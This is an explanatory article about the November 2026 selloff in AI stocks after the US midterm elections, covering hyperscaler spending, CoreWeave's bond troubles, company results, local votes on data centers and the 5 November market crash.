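# How the November 2026 AI stock selloff unfolded after the US midterm elections

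## The AI investment boom and its weak points before the election

In November 2026, shares of companies connected with artificial intelligence (AI) fell sharply around the world in a broad, fast selloff. The heaviest selling began after Democrats made large gains in the US midterm elections of 3 November. The chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned on 12 November, and by 20 November the Nasdaq composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, had lost all its gains for the year. AI shares had already peaked in early October, and a run of company results drove the Nasdaq down more in the last two trading days of that month than it had fallen in the previous four weeks.

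The selloff hit the "AI trade", Wall Street's name for buying shares of companies that investors expect to profit from AI, chiefly chipmakers, memory makers, cloud companies (which rent out computing power) and data-center suppliers. The market analyst Jim Bianco put the trade's rise at more than 500% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a record high on 6 October 2026, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). That is nearly 60% a year. Even after the post-election selling, some AI stocks still had large gains for the year. On 5 November the memory supplier SanDisk had lost half its price in a month but was still up more than 250% for 2026, as Laidley reported in *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout* (2026). Micron, which also makes memory chips, was up nearly 140%.

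Investors had learned to hold their AI shares through selloffs. Bianco ranked the plunge of 30 October as only the seventh-largest AI selloff in two years, and anyone who had held on through the earlier ones had still seen a record high on 6 October. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) describes how, for months, trouble had occasionally surfaced at a smaller company with too much debt, and each time the biggest companies' profits had calmed Wall Street. Investors could therefore believe that the risky borrowing was happening elsewhere.

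### How the money moved

The chain starts with businesses that pay to use AI models. Tully found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had 11,900 customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, which it rents from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta are hyperscalers, companies that build and run very large data centers.

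Tully puts processors and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost, so most of what the hyperscalers spend on a new site goes to Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom for processors, and to memory makers such as Micron and SanDisk. Builders and power suppliers, including the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, also depend on the construction. Younger companies known as "neoclouds", the largest of which is CoreWeave, buy Nvidia processors, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. By 2026, lenders were financing the hyperscalers too.

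Some of these companies have several roles in the chain. Nvidia backs CoreWeave and sells it chips. Amazon rents computing to Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models through its own cloud, and has booked large gains on its investments in Anthropic ($9.5 billion before tax in the third quarter of 2025 alone). Because of these ties, one sale could lift several share prices in good times, but doubts about the final customer also extended to every company in the chain.

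Companies in the chain have conflicting interests because one company's expense is the next one's revenue. On 14 September, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, interpreted the split as investors starting to separate the companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. A slowdown in spending could leave the hyperscalers with more cash, but it would mean fewer orders for chipmakers.

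The companies' planned capital spending, meaning money put into long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips, was very large even for them. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) put the plans for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of about $740 billion. *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (Reuters, 2026) gives more than $700 billion for the US technology giants, and *The AI Selloff Meets Election Day* (Remsburg, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate of roughly $900 billion. The totals presumably differ because they cover different companies and purchases.

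Signed commitments are harder to undo than one-year spending plans. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web (October 2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The count includes energy contracts and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI, so it somewhat overstates the companies' AI commitments.

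For most of the boom, the hyperscalers paid for the build-out from their earnings, but that changed in 2026. The Next Web reported that the spending had pushed free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, below zero at both Alphabet and Meta. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank found the same at most US hyperscalers, with debt filling the gap and some of that debt held off their balance sheets. The bank also cited forecasts that the biggest US technology firms could spend a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030.

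A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable and growing, as Amazon was. But to keep building at the same pace, it has to draw on savings, borrow, or sell shares, so it comes to depend on the cost of raising money.

### Why interest rates mattered so much

A share is a claim on future profits, and a dollar that arrives later is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn interest in the meantime. The value today of a sum $F$ that falls due in $n$ years, at a yearly rate $r$, is

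$$PV = \frac{F}{(1+r)^n}$$

A promise of $100 in ten years is worth 100 ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or about $67.60, today when discounted at 4% a year. At 5%, it is worth 100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about $61.40. The higher rate lowers its value by 9%, even though the promised amount and people's confidence in receiving it haven't changed.

A higher discount rate reduces the present value of later payments more. The same step from 4% to 5% takes less than 1% off the value of $100 due next year, but about 17% off $100 due in twenty years. AI companies were asking investors to value money that was many years away. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in late October that its cloud unit could become a business worth more than $1 trillion in the next five to ten years, as D'Innocenzio reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). That timing is close to the ten-year example,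 and the outcome is also uncertain.

Investors use the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds, the yearly return on lending to the American government for a decade, as their benchmark rate. In October 2026 it topped 5.30%, its highest level since 2002, according to AP's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Expensive oil and persistent inflation kept it high. Higher rates reduce the present value of a company's future profits, and they also raise its interest costs if it borrows to build.

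Estimates by Luke Lango, a newsletter editor whom Remsburg quotes, suggest how thin the margin for this could be. He put the rough return on each new dollar of AI spending at about 19% at Microsoft, 12% at Alphabet, 9% to 10% at Amazon and 8% at Meta, against a cost of capital of 9% to 10%. Lango took his figures as a reason to buy, and his publisher sells stock picks, so they call for some caution. Even on his numbers, though, Amazon only broke even and Meta fell short, and a cost of capital one percentage point higher would have left Amazon short too.

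### October: CoreWeave and the bond market

Bianco's date for the peak, 6 October, is one analyst's reading of one group of shares, but the chip stocks support it. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the large chip companies, fell for six trading days in a row up to Wednesday 14 October, as Phillips and Peck noted in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (2026). That puts the first loss on 7 October, the day after Bianco's peak. By the 14th the index was down 7.5% for the month.

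CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% that Wednesday, their worst day since February. Its bonds fell for a second day, and their yield passed 15%. A bond's payments are fixed, so its yield rises when its price falls. The yield is roughly the interest rate CoreWeave would have to offer on new debt. The company had issued bonds in June at 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), which cites Reuters. At 15%, a new $1 billion loan would cost about $53 million more a year in interest than at the June rate.

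CoreWeave needed a lot of such loans. It planned capital spending of $35 billion to $39 billion in 2026, while analysts expected revenue of nearly $13 billion and a loss of $2.13 billion. The company reported debt of $35.6 billion as of 30 June, and Reuters put the figure at around $50 billion in mid-October. If CoreWeave had to refinance all $50 billion at 15%, it would owe $7.5 billion a year in interest, more than half of its expected revenue. No lender was about to demand that at once, but the size of the potential bill shows why John Atkins of PitchBook, a financial data company, told Phillips and Peck that people were "taking a dim view" of speculative borrowing that would need refinancing at very high rates. The chips bought with these loans also lose value as Nvidia releases newer ones.

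On 15 October the yield on another CoreWeave bond, due in 2031, rose above 16%. The price of insuring the company's debt against default reached about 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured sum, a year. Reuters put the implied chance of default within five years at nearly 63%, up from about 30% a year earlier.

The 63% chance of default assumes that lenders would recover half their money. A yearly premium of 10% is then fair if defaults occur at a steady rate of 20% a year, which makes the chance of surviving five years $e^{-0.2 \times 5}$, or 37%. If lenders would recover only 40%, the chance of default is about 57%. Sellers of insurance also charge extra for bearing the risk, so the true odds were probably lower than either figure. The doubling in a year is harder to attribute to the recovery assumption or this extra charge.

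CoreWeave is small compared with Amazon, but its troubles worried Microsoft shareholders because investors used it to gauge sentiment about AI. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) quotes a portfolio manager who called it a "bellwether for AI sentiment". The same report found that an exchange-traded fund tracking US "junk" bonds, the debt of companies with weak credit, had fallen into a loss for the year. The average yield on such debt was 8.41% on 14 October, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Several companies, including Firmus, an Australian data-center operator backed by Nvidia, postponed their initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public.

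The trigger for the selling on the 14th is less clear. September inflation, reported that morning, was higher than economists expected and briefly sent the ten-year Treasury yield above 5.30%. That rise had reversed by the close as nervous investors bought government bonds, but CoreWeave's shares and bonds stayed down. Higher rates may therefore have started the selling, but the worry about CoreWeave continued after they fell back. Michael Intrator, its chief executive, told staff in a memo that there would be periods when the market "misunderstands and acts irrationally". The shares fell by more than a quarter over the five trading days to 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026).

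Hedge funds sold AI shares in July and again in October. Many of them use leverage, which means they borrow to hold more shares than their own capital would buy. After losses, a leveraged fund can face a margin call, in which the lender demands that it add cash or sell holdings.

### Anthropic opens its books

On 26 October Anthropic filed for its IPO, which followed in November. The filing gave investors their first detailed look at a leading AI developer's accounts, and it encouraged them for a day or two. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, roughly 13.5 times the figure for a year earlier, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The headline loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that holders can convert into shares, and the notes had gained value along with the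 company. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

This was about the best evidence available to AI investors that the customers at the start of the chain were real. Anthropic's revenue for every dollar it spent on computing also rose, from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic had signed seven agreements for computing capacity and equipment worth $630 billion. It cannot cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion, and owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. At the second quarter's pace, its revenue was about $46 billion a year, so the fixed commitments equalled more than nine years of sales. They will soon look manageable relative to revenue if it keeps multiplying, but not if growth slows to a merely respectable rate.

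These commitments also matter to shareholders of other companies. Remsburg reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had about $1.8 trillion of contracted cloud orders between them, and optimists cited this backlog as proof of demand. The backlog consists of contracts like Anthropic's, so the cloud companies' future income depends on whether AI developers can pay. Even Anthropic, perhaps the healthiest of them, would have to grow several times over to pay comfortably.

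### Alphabet, Amazon and Intel

Alphabet reported its third-quarter results late on Wednesday 28 October. Revenue rose 25% from a year earlier to $127.6 billion, but earnings were $2.12 a share, below the roughly $3.01 analysts had expected, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter. Its free cash flow was negative for the second consecutive quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026).

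The next day the company's Class A shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years earlier. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Besides the 30% profit miss, investors were worried that growth in the search-advertising business was slowing even though Google's searches were growing at their fastest pace in five years. Lang and Uberti attributed part of the slowdown to queries in "AI mode", the feature in which Google answers with an AI model. Alphabet was spending record sums on a technology that seemed to earn less per question than the product it was replacing. Bank of America now valued the search business at about 10 times its yearly earnings, against 18.7 times for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Lichtenberg pointed out in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*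 (2026) that even oil and gas companies get a higher multiple than the search business did.

Yet four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose on 29 October, and the index would have gained without Alphabet. KLA, which makes equipment for producing semiconductors, rose 5.5% after reporting good results. The ten-year Treasury yield fell that day from 5.05% to 4.94%, so higher borrowing costs can't have triggered the index's fall. Investors were selling Alphabet because its spending had brought in too little, and had not yet concluded that suppliers would suffer.

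Amazon reported its results that evening. Sales at its cloud unit, AWS, grew 39% to $46.0 billion, the fastest growth in nearly five years, and Amazon (2026) announced its highest operating margin ever. The shares still fell 7% in after-hours trading. Total revenue missed forecasts, partly because the Prime Day sale had moved into the previous quarter in most large countries, and the company gave a cautious outlook for the holiday season.

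Amazon's operations had generated $168.3 billion in cash over twelve months, 29% more than in the year before, but its net purchases of property and equipment came to about $210.7 billion. That left free cash flow at minus $42.4 billion, down from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Remsburg reports that capital spending in the third quarter alone was $77.3 billion, or about $840 million a day, more than double the $35 billion of a year earlier. Jassy kept his plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and forecast that AWS would grow by 40% in each of the next two years. There was a decent case for the plan. AWS was growing faster, customers were taking capacity as quickly as Amazon could install it, and by Lango's count the company's earnings covered its interest bill about 16 times over. But shareholders would have to wait for the returns, and Alphabet's results the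 day before had shown the risk of waiting.

Intel, whose main business is processors for personal computers, gave investors a different reason to sell. It beat earnings estimates for the quarter, and its data-center revenue rose nearly 80% to $7.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). But it forecast revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion for the last quarter of the year, while analysts had expected $17.1 billion, as MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026) reported. Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said customers were signaling a slowdown in PCs because of memory prices and shortages.

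The AI boom was reducing Intel's sales of laptop processors. Data centers had bought so much memory that its price shot up, which made computers more expensive and led companies to put off replacing laptops. On Friday 30 October, Intel's shares fell 28.58%, according to The Korea Daily's *Intel Stock Crash* (2026), which calls it the worst drop since 1974. Lang and Uberti call it the worst on record.

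This time the rest of the industry fell too. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index dropped more than 7% on the day, and chip companies lost $1 trillion in market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap*. Intel accounted for around $140 billion of that. Most of the loss therefore fell on companies that had reported nothing that day, even though Intel's data-center figures indicated strong demand for AI equipment. Most likely, investors with huge gains in memory and chip shares saw a sign that prices had risen high enough to deter buyers, and sold without waiting to see whether the same would happen in AI.

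### Where prices stood on 2 November

The Nasdaq fell 5.2% in October, its worst month since March 2025. About four-fifths of that loss came on the last two trading days. By month's end, the chip index had lost more than 15%, well beyond the 10% fall from a recent high that defines a correction. Alphabet and Meta were both more than 20% below their highs, the usual threshold for a bear market.

AI shares fell again on Monday 2 November, the day before the vote. A morning rally faded, as Choe wrote in *More drops for AI and tech stocks overshadow gains*. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 2.66%, even though Anthropic published its third-quarter results that day and oil dropped by more than 7% on reports of possible talks between the United States and Iran. Seven of the index's eleven sectors rose, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, gained 0.41%, according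 to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech sell-off offsets industrial gains* (2026). Investors were still moving money from AI into other shares and had not begun to leave the stock market altogether.

The closing levels below come from AP and Xinhua; those for 28 and 30 October follow from the daily changes that they reported.

| Index | 28 October | 29 October | 30 October | 2 November | Change over the three sessions |
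|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,743.98 | 7,720.39 | 7,580.07 | 7,541.40 | −2.6% |
| Nasdaq composite | 26,549.85 | 26,184.72 | 25,437.00 | 25,164.32 | −5.2% |
| Dow Jones | 52,475.10 | 52,342.56 | 51,770.31 | 51,983.98 | −0.9% |

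## The election result and the fear of limits on data centers

AI shares recovered a little on Election Day, Tuesday 3 November. The S&P 500 gained 0.36% and the Nasdaq composite 0.83%, while the Dow lost 0.38%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (2026). Broadcom rose 3.07%, and Nvidia and Micron each gained more than 2%. Technology rose while seven of the eleven sectors fell, reversing Monday's pattern. AMD gained 3.65% before reporting its quarterly results after the close. The results and the forecast for the next quarter both beat Wall Street's expectations on strong demand from data centers, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,590 Points on Midterm Relief*. Traders therefore had new evidence, as the votes came in, that companies were still buying AI chips.

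### Election night

Regular stock trading in New York ends at 4 p.m. Eastern time, but futures, which are contracts on an index's future level, trade through the night. By 10:12 p.m., Nasdaq futures had fallen 2.07%, S&P 500 futures 1.12% and Dow futures 0.73%, Ma reported in *Stock futures plunge as blue tsunami hits red states* (2026). By then, Democrats had won the Senate seat in South Carolina, normally a safe Republican state, and held healthy leads in Texas and Kansas. Their candidates for governor were ahead in Texas and Ohio, where developers had been building data centers quickly.

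Most races were still undecided at that hour. South Carolina is the only result that Ma describes as settled, which makes it the most likely moment for futures to have turned. But the partial counts from Texas and Ohio mattered more for data centers and arrived the same evening, so it is hard to attribute the fall to a single race.

Investors had a second reason to dislike a Democratic sweep. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market strategist, had warned on Monday night that it could complicate talks over government spending and the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing. He argued that long standoffs could push Treasury yields higher and weigh on shares. But bond prices rose sharply while Nasdaq futures were falling, according to Morningstar's *Stock Futures Turn Higher, Treasurys Strengthen After Democratic Sweep* (2026). Traders who feared a budget fight would have sold government bonds.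 Nasdaq futures also fell far more than Dow futures, which suggests that AI was the main worry.

Stock futures recovered their losses before dawn. Dow futures were up 0.4% at 3:51 a.m., according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Futures Rise After Earlier Losses as Democrats Win Control of Congress* (2026), and half an hour later Morningstar reported that all three contracts were up. Nannette Hechler-Fayd'herbe, head of investment strategy at the bank Lombard Odier, called the first drop a knee-jerk response to a surprise. Investors now expected a Democratic Congress and a Republican president to keep each other in check. AMD's results also helped, and its shares were up more than 7% before the market opened.

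### What the voters decided

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate. The Senate races in Alaska and Mississippi were still undecided on 6 November, but they could not change which party controlled the chamber (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks*, 2026). President Donald Trump accepted the results, which removed the risk of a long dispute.

The large Democratic gains, which commentators called a "blue wave", extended to the states. According to Remsburg's *What the Democrats’ Sweep Means for the AI Trade* (2026), Democrats took several governorships from Republicans, including those of Ohio and Texas, where Gina Hinojosa unseated the three-term governor, Greg Abbott. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent Jon Husted after running advertisements that called Husted the "face of data centers". Democrats will also control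 a majority of state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a newsletter from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

CNBC and Ballotpedia both counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers across 10 states. The industry lost 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, as Trapnell reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Fortune counted 45 measures but also found only one that went the industry's way, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026).

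The measures varied a lot in strength. Voters approved 27 that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and Bonatesta classes five of these as full bans and twelve as partial bans. Several Ohio towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Trenton, also in Ohio, voted 80% to 20% for a ban aimed at an 18-building Amazon campus. In the remaining 13 contests, voters presumably rejected proposals that would have helped developers. Four of those were referendums in Wilmington, Ohio, where about 80% of voters rejected rezoning for a data-center project each time.

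The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people. Its voters rejected, 325 to 105, a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large developments. The rule would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Greenwood reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026) that Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the measure but disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers.

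Few of these places were large enough to affect the national build-out. Their votes mattered to investors mainly as a sign of what would be popular with voters for politicians elsewhere. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll had found that 71% of people in Ohio, which has more than 200 data centers in operation, favored a temporary ban on new ones. Keith Parker of the Swiss bank UBS said exit polls showed that most voters opposed new data centers in their own communities.

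### The rally of 4 November

On Wednesday the Dow rose 1,569 points, or 3%, its best session after a midterm election since 1982. The S&P 500 gained 1.6% and the Nasdaq 1.4%. Oil fell about 8% as investors bet that a Democratic Congress would push to end the war with Iran, and the ten-year Treasury yield slipped to 4.89%. Some of the buying came from investors who had protected themselves against a contested election, like those of 2000 and 2020, and no longer needed the protection.

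During the rally, investors were selling shares in companies that supply data centers. At 9:56 a.m. the Nasdaq was up 2% even though 25 of the 30 stocks in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index were down, according to a post by the research firm Bespoke cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nasdaq Up 2% While 25 of 30 Philly SOX Stocks Fall* (2026). By the close, Nvidia had fallen 3.2% and a fund that holds the big chip companies had fallen 2.8%. AMD closed up only 1% after a larger early gain.

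Companies that supply or operate data centers fell further. Vistra, a power producer, dropped 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, dropped 13%, as Gioino reported in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026). CoreWeave lost 9.9%. Applied Digital fell 6.7%, even though the vote in Harwood had gone its way.

Meanwhile Microsoft gained 6.7%, Amazon 6.1% and Alphabet 3.2%. Investors favored the hyperscalers over their suppliers, as they had on 14 September. The hyperscalers would spend less if data center construction slowed. Some analysts argued that political pushback could shrink an AI bubble without causing a crash.

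Other shares also moved on the election result. First Solar soared, while defense companies mostly fell on the prospect of a calmer Middle East, according to AP's *U.S. stocks rally as Wall Street tries to sort winners from losers* (2026). SpaceX, whose chief, Elon Musk, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on Republican candidates, lost 3.8%. Since investors were trading on the result industry by industry, it is reasonable to read the losses at Vistra and Vertiv as a reaction to the election too.

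### The crash of 5 November

The selling resumed in Asia overnight. South Korea's Kospi index, which is heavily weighted toward memory makers, closed down 5.28% after trading halts, and Taiwan's main index lost 3.2%. Japan's Nikkei fell 1.79%.

When New York opened on Thursday, US shares were mixed and only the AI chip companies were falling hard, according to AP's *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). Sixteen minutes into the session, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down 5.68%, AMD 10.23% and SanDisk 10.90%, according to a flash report in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, *美股半导体板块遭遇重挫 费城半导体指数跌超5% AMD、闪迪跌逾10%* (2026). Nvidia was down only 3.96%.

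Then the rest of the market fell. Gioino put the loss in the first hour at more than $2 trillion. By late morning the S&P 500 was down 3.2%, Nvidia 8.3% and CoreWeave 14.9%, according to AP's *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026). In the early afternoon the S&P 500 was down 3.9%, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026), and the loss grew again before the close.

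The S&P 500 closed down 4.4%, its worst day since Trump's tariff announcements of April 2025. The Nasdaq composite lost 5.5%, which left it 11.9% below its 6 October record and therefore in a correction. The closing levels come from *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Xinhua, Gioino, Kiplinger and Stanciuc, 2026).

| Index | 3 November | 4 November | 5 November | Change on 5 November | Change over both sessions |
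|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,568.92 | 7,688.62 | 7,353.73 | −4.4% | −2.8% |
| Nasdaq composite | 25,372.01 | 25,736 | 24,315 | −5.5% | −4.2% |
| Dow Jones | 51,786.72 | 53,356 | 51,523 | −3.4% | −0.5% |

The Nasdaq-100, which holds the largest companies on the exchange, fell 6.4% and lost roughly $2.3 trillion in value. The chip index closed down 11.48%, according to EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026).

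All eleven sectors of the S&P 500 fell, technology by far the most, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout*. SanDisk lost 22.3% and Micron 17.5%. Nvidia fell 9.3%, its worst day since January 2025, which left its shares down 2.6% for the year. About five weeks earlier, the company had reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion. AMD fell 17.3%, according to AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), although EconoTimes gives 13.53%. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, lost 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell 2% to 4%.

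Investors who sold shares bought government bonds. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on the day. Laidley reported that at midday gold futures were up nearly 1% and Bitcoin had dropped below $76,000, from more than $80,000 overnight. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing, rose more than 65% to 27.45, its largest one-day increase in over two years.

### From the ballot box to chip orders

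The political explanation for the crash depends on newly elected officials acting against data centers in ways that slow permits or raise the price of power. Companies would then build fewer sites and order fewer chips, and chipmakers' profits would fall.

Parker wrote that governors who favored data-center pauses had won in several states, including Texas. Brown had made data centers a central theme of the Ohio campaign, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who votes with the Democrats, had called for a national moratorium, as Almazora noted in *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (2026). But the new governors and members of Congress would not take office until January, and they had very different powers to carry out promises to limit data centers.

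Congress had the least room to limit data centers. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats were short of that. Trump could also veto any bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics therefore thought the size of the Democratic gains did "not change too much" in the near-term policy outlook. Remsburg pointed out that a Democratic Congress could still hold hearings and stall the permitting reforms the industry wanted. Those reforms would have sped up construction, so blocking them would hurt developers even without new restrictions.

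Governors could do more, because in both Texas and Ohio they appoint the regulators who decide what data centers pay for electricity. A new governor could make a site more expensive without banning anything, though these regulators serve staggered terms and are normally replaced one at a time. A statewide pause would usually require legislation. Parker expected state regulation to have the biggest near-term effect on shares.

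Towns and counties had the most direct power, since a local ban or a refused rezoning can stop a project. But each covers only a small area, so a developer blocked in Trenton can try another county or state. Moving would delay the project by some months and might mean a worse connection to the grid.

Higher electricity prices may not reduce construction much. Remsburg expected the build-out to continue at a slower pace, with data centers supplying more of their own electricity, often from natural gas. Companies had begun to arrange this before the results were known. On Election Day, the pipeline company Energy Transfer approved a $1.6 billion gas pipeline and said it had signed a ten-year supply deal with a hyperscaler. The research firm Bernstein had estimated before the election that 55% of planned data-center development faced political risk, but it thought economic incentives might outweigh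 the opposition.

Chip orders depend on the total number of sites that go ahead. Canceling a site would eliminate a large order, while delaying or relocating it would only postpone the order. Because computing capacity was still scarce, other projects could probably use the chips that a delayed one did not need. AMD's forecast, two days before the crash, showed no drop in demand.

A rough calculation shows how much delay the falls in share prices would imply. If all of a company's future profits arrive $d$ years later than expected, and investors discount them at a yearly rate $r$, the fraction of present value lost is

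$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^d}$$

At a discount rate of 10%, delaying a company's profits by one year reduces their present value by about 9%, and delaying them by two years reduces it by about 17%. Nvidia's fall on 5 November thus matches a one-year delay to all its future profits, including those from sales to countries where American governors have no authority. AMD's fall matches a two-year delay, and SanDisk's matches a delay of more than two and a half years.

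Bernstein's figure gives a milder case. If chipmakers' profits depended entirely on the pipeline Bernstein measured, and the whole 55% at political risk slipped by a year while the rest went ahead on time, the loss would be about 5%, less than half of what Nvidia lost over the two sessions. A delay of plausible length therefore doesn't explain falls of 17% or 22% in a day. Investors could also have feared outright cancellations or many years of slower growth, either of which would justify a bigger fall.

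### How well politics explains the fall

The case for the political explanation is strongest when the two sessions are taken together. The Dow ended Thursday only 0.5% below its Election Day close, so shares outside technology had lost little overall. Among AI companies, suppliers to data centers fell heavily, while two of the largest companies that pay for data centers gained.

| Company | Place in the AI trade | 4 November | 5 November | Both sessions |
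|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI chips | −9.9% | −9.8% | −18.7% |
| AMD | Makes chips | +1.0% | −17.3% | −16.5% |
| Nvidia | Makes chips | −3.2% | −9.3% | −12.2% |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | +3.2% | −2.2% | +0.9% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | +6.7% | −3.6% | +2.9% |

Fear of less data center construction would produce this pattern. A general loss of faith in AI should have hurt Microsoft and Alphabet too, because both were spending enormous sums on it. The day's other news does not explain the selloff either. Fewer Americans had filed for unemployment benefits, and productivity growth had beaten forecasts. Two Federal Reserve officials hinted at further interest-rate rises, but bond yields fell.

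The timing fits less well, because about two-thirds of the Nasdaq composite's fall came before anyone knew the result. AI shares had been sliding for a month. The Nasdaq fell 2.6% on 22 October, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026), and disappointing company results followed at the end of the month. The Nasdaq-100 was in a correction by Monday 2 November. The Nasdaq composite lost about 3,285 points between its record on 6 October and the close on 5 November, and it had lost about 2,228 of those by the close on Election Day. Some investors may have sold early because they expected Democratic gains, but the overnight drop in futures suggests that the scale of the victory surprised most of them.

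There was no major political news between Wednesday morning and Thursday's crash. Traders had known about Congress, Texas and Ohio for a full session, and they had bought stocks during it. Still, investors sometimes need a day to work out what an event means for a particular industry, and Wednesday's relief may have hidden their doubts about AI. The other new information on Thursday came from Qualcomm, whose main business is chips for phones. It had forecast slightly lower earnings than analysts expected, and its shares fell 9.5%. The disappointment was small compared with the chip index's fall of more than 11%, but it gave nervous investors another reason to sell.

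Thursday's biggest losses also cast doubt on the idea that fear of data center limits drove the selloff. Permits and power prices should matter most to companies that build, power or run data centers in the United States, and those companies did fall furthest on Wednesday. But on Thursday memory makers, which sell worldwide, fell furthest. CoreWeave, which needs new sites to grow, was down 14.9% in the late morning but closed down 9.8%. The loss at SanDisk, a memory maker, roughly doubled after the first 15 minutes.

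Before the crash, SanDisk's shares had roughly quadrupled in 2026 and Micron's had roughly tripled. David Bahnsen, chief investment officer of an investment firm, blamed valuations that had become "completely disconnected from reality". David Sekera, a strategist at Morningstar, attributed the panic to fear of the new governors, but he also thought that shares in commodity hardware makers had risen "too far, too fast" on short-term shortages and had further to fall. These explanations are compatible. The political scare gave investors a reason to sell, and they sold most heavily the stocks in which they had the most profit to lose.

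The fall in all eleven sectors is harder to connect with data-center permits. JPMorgan and Boeing were each down 4% in the afternoon, and Ohio's zoning rules have little to do with banks or aircraft. One possible link is the wider economy. Tim Holland, chief investment officer at the investment firm Orion, called AI capital spending the biggest economic tailwind of the past three years, and a slowdown would affect many companies with no direct connection to chips. Lower bond yields are consistent with fear of a slowdown, but also with investors simply moving to safer assets. Bitcoin's slide suggests that investors were selling risky assets of every kind, some because they had borrowed and had to sell.

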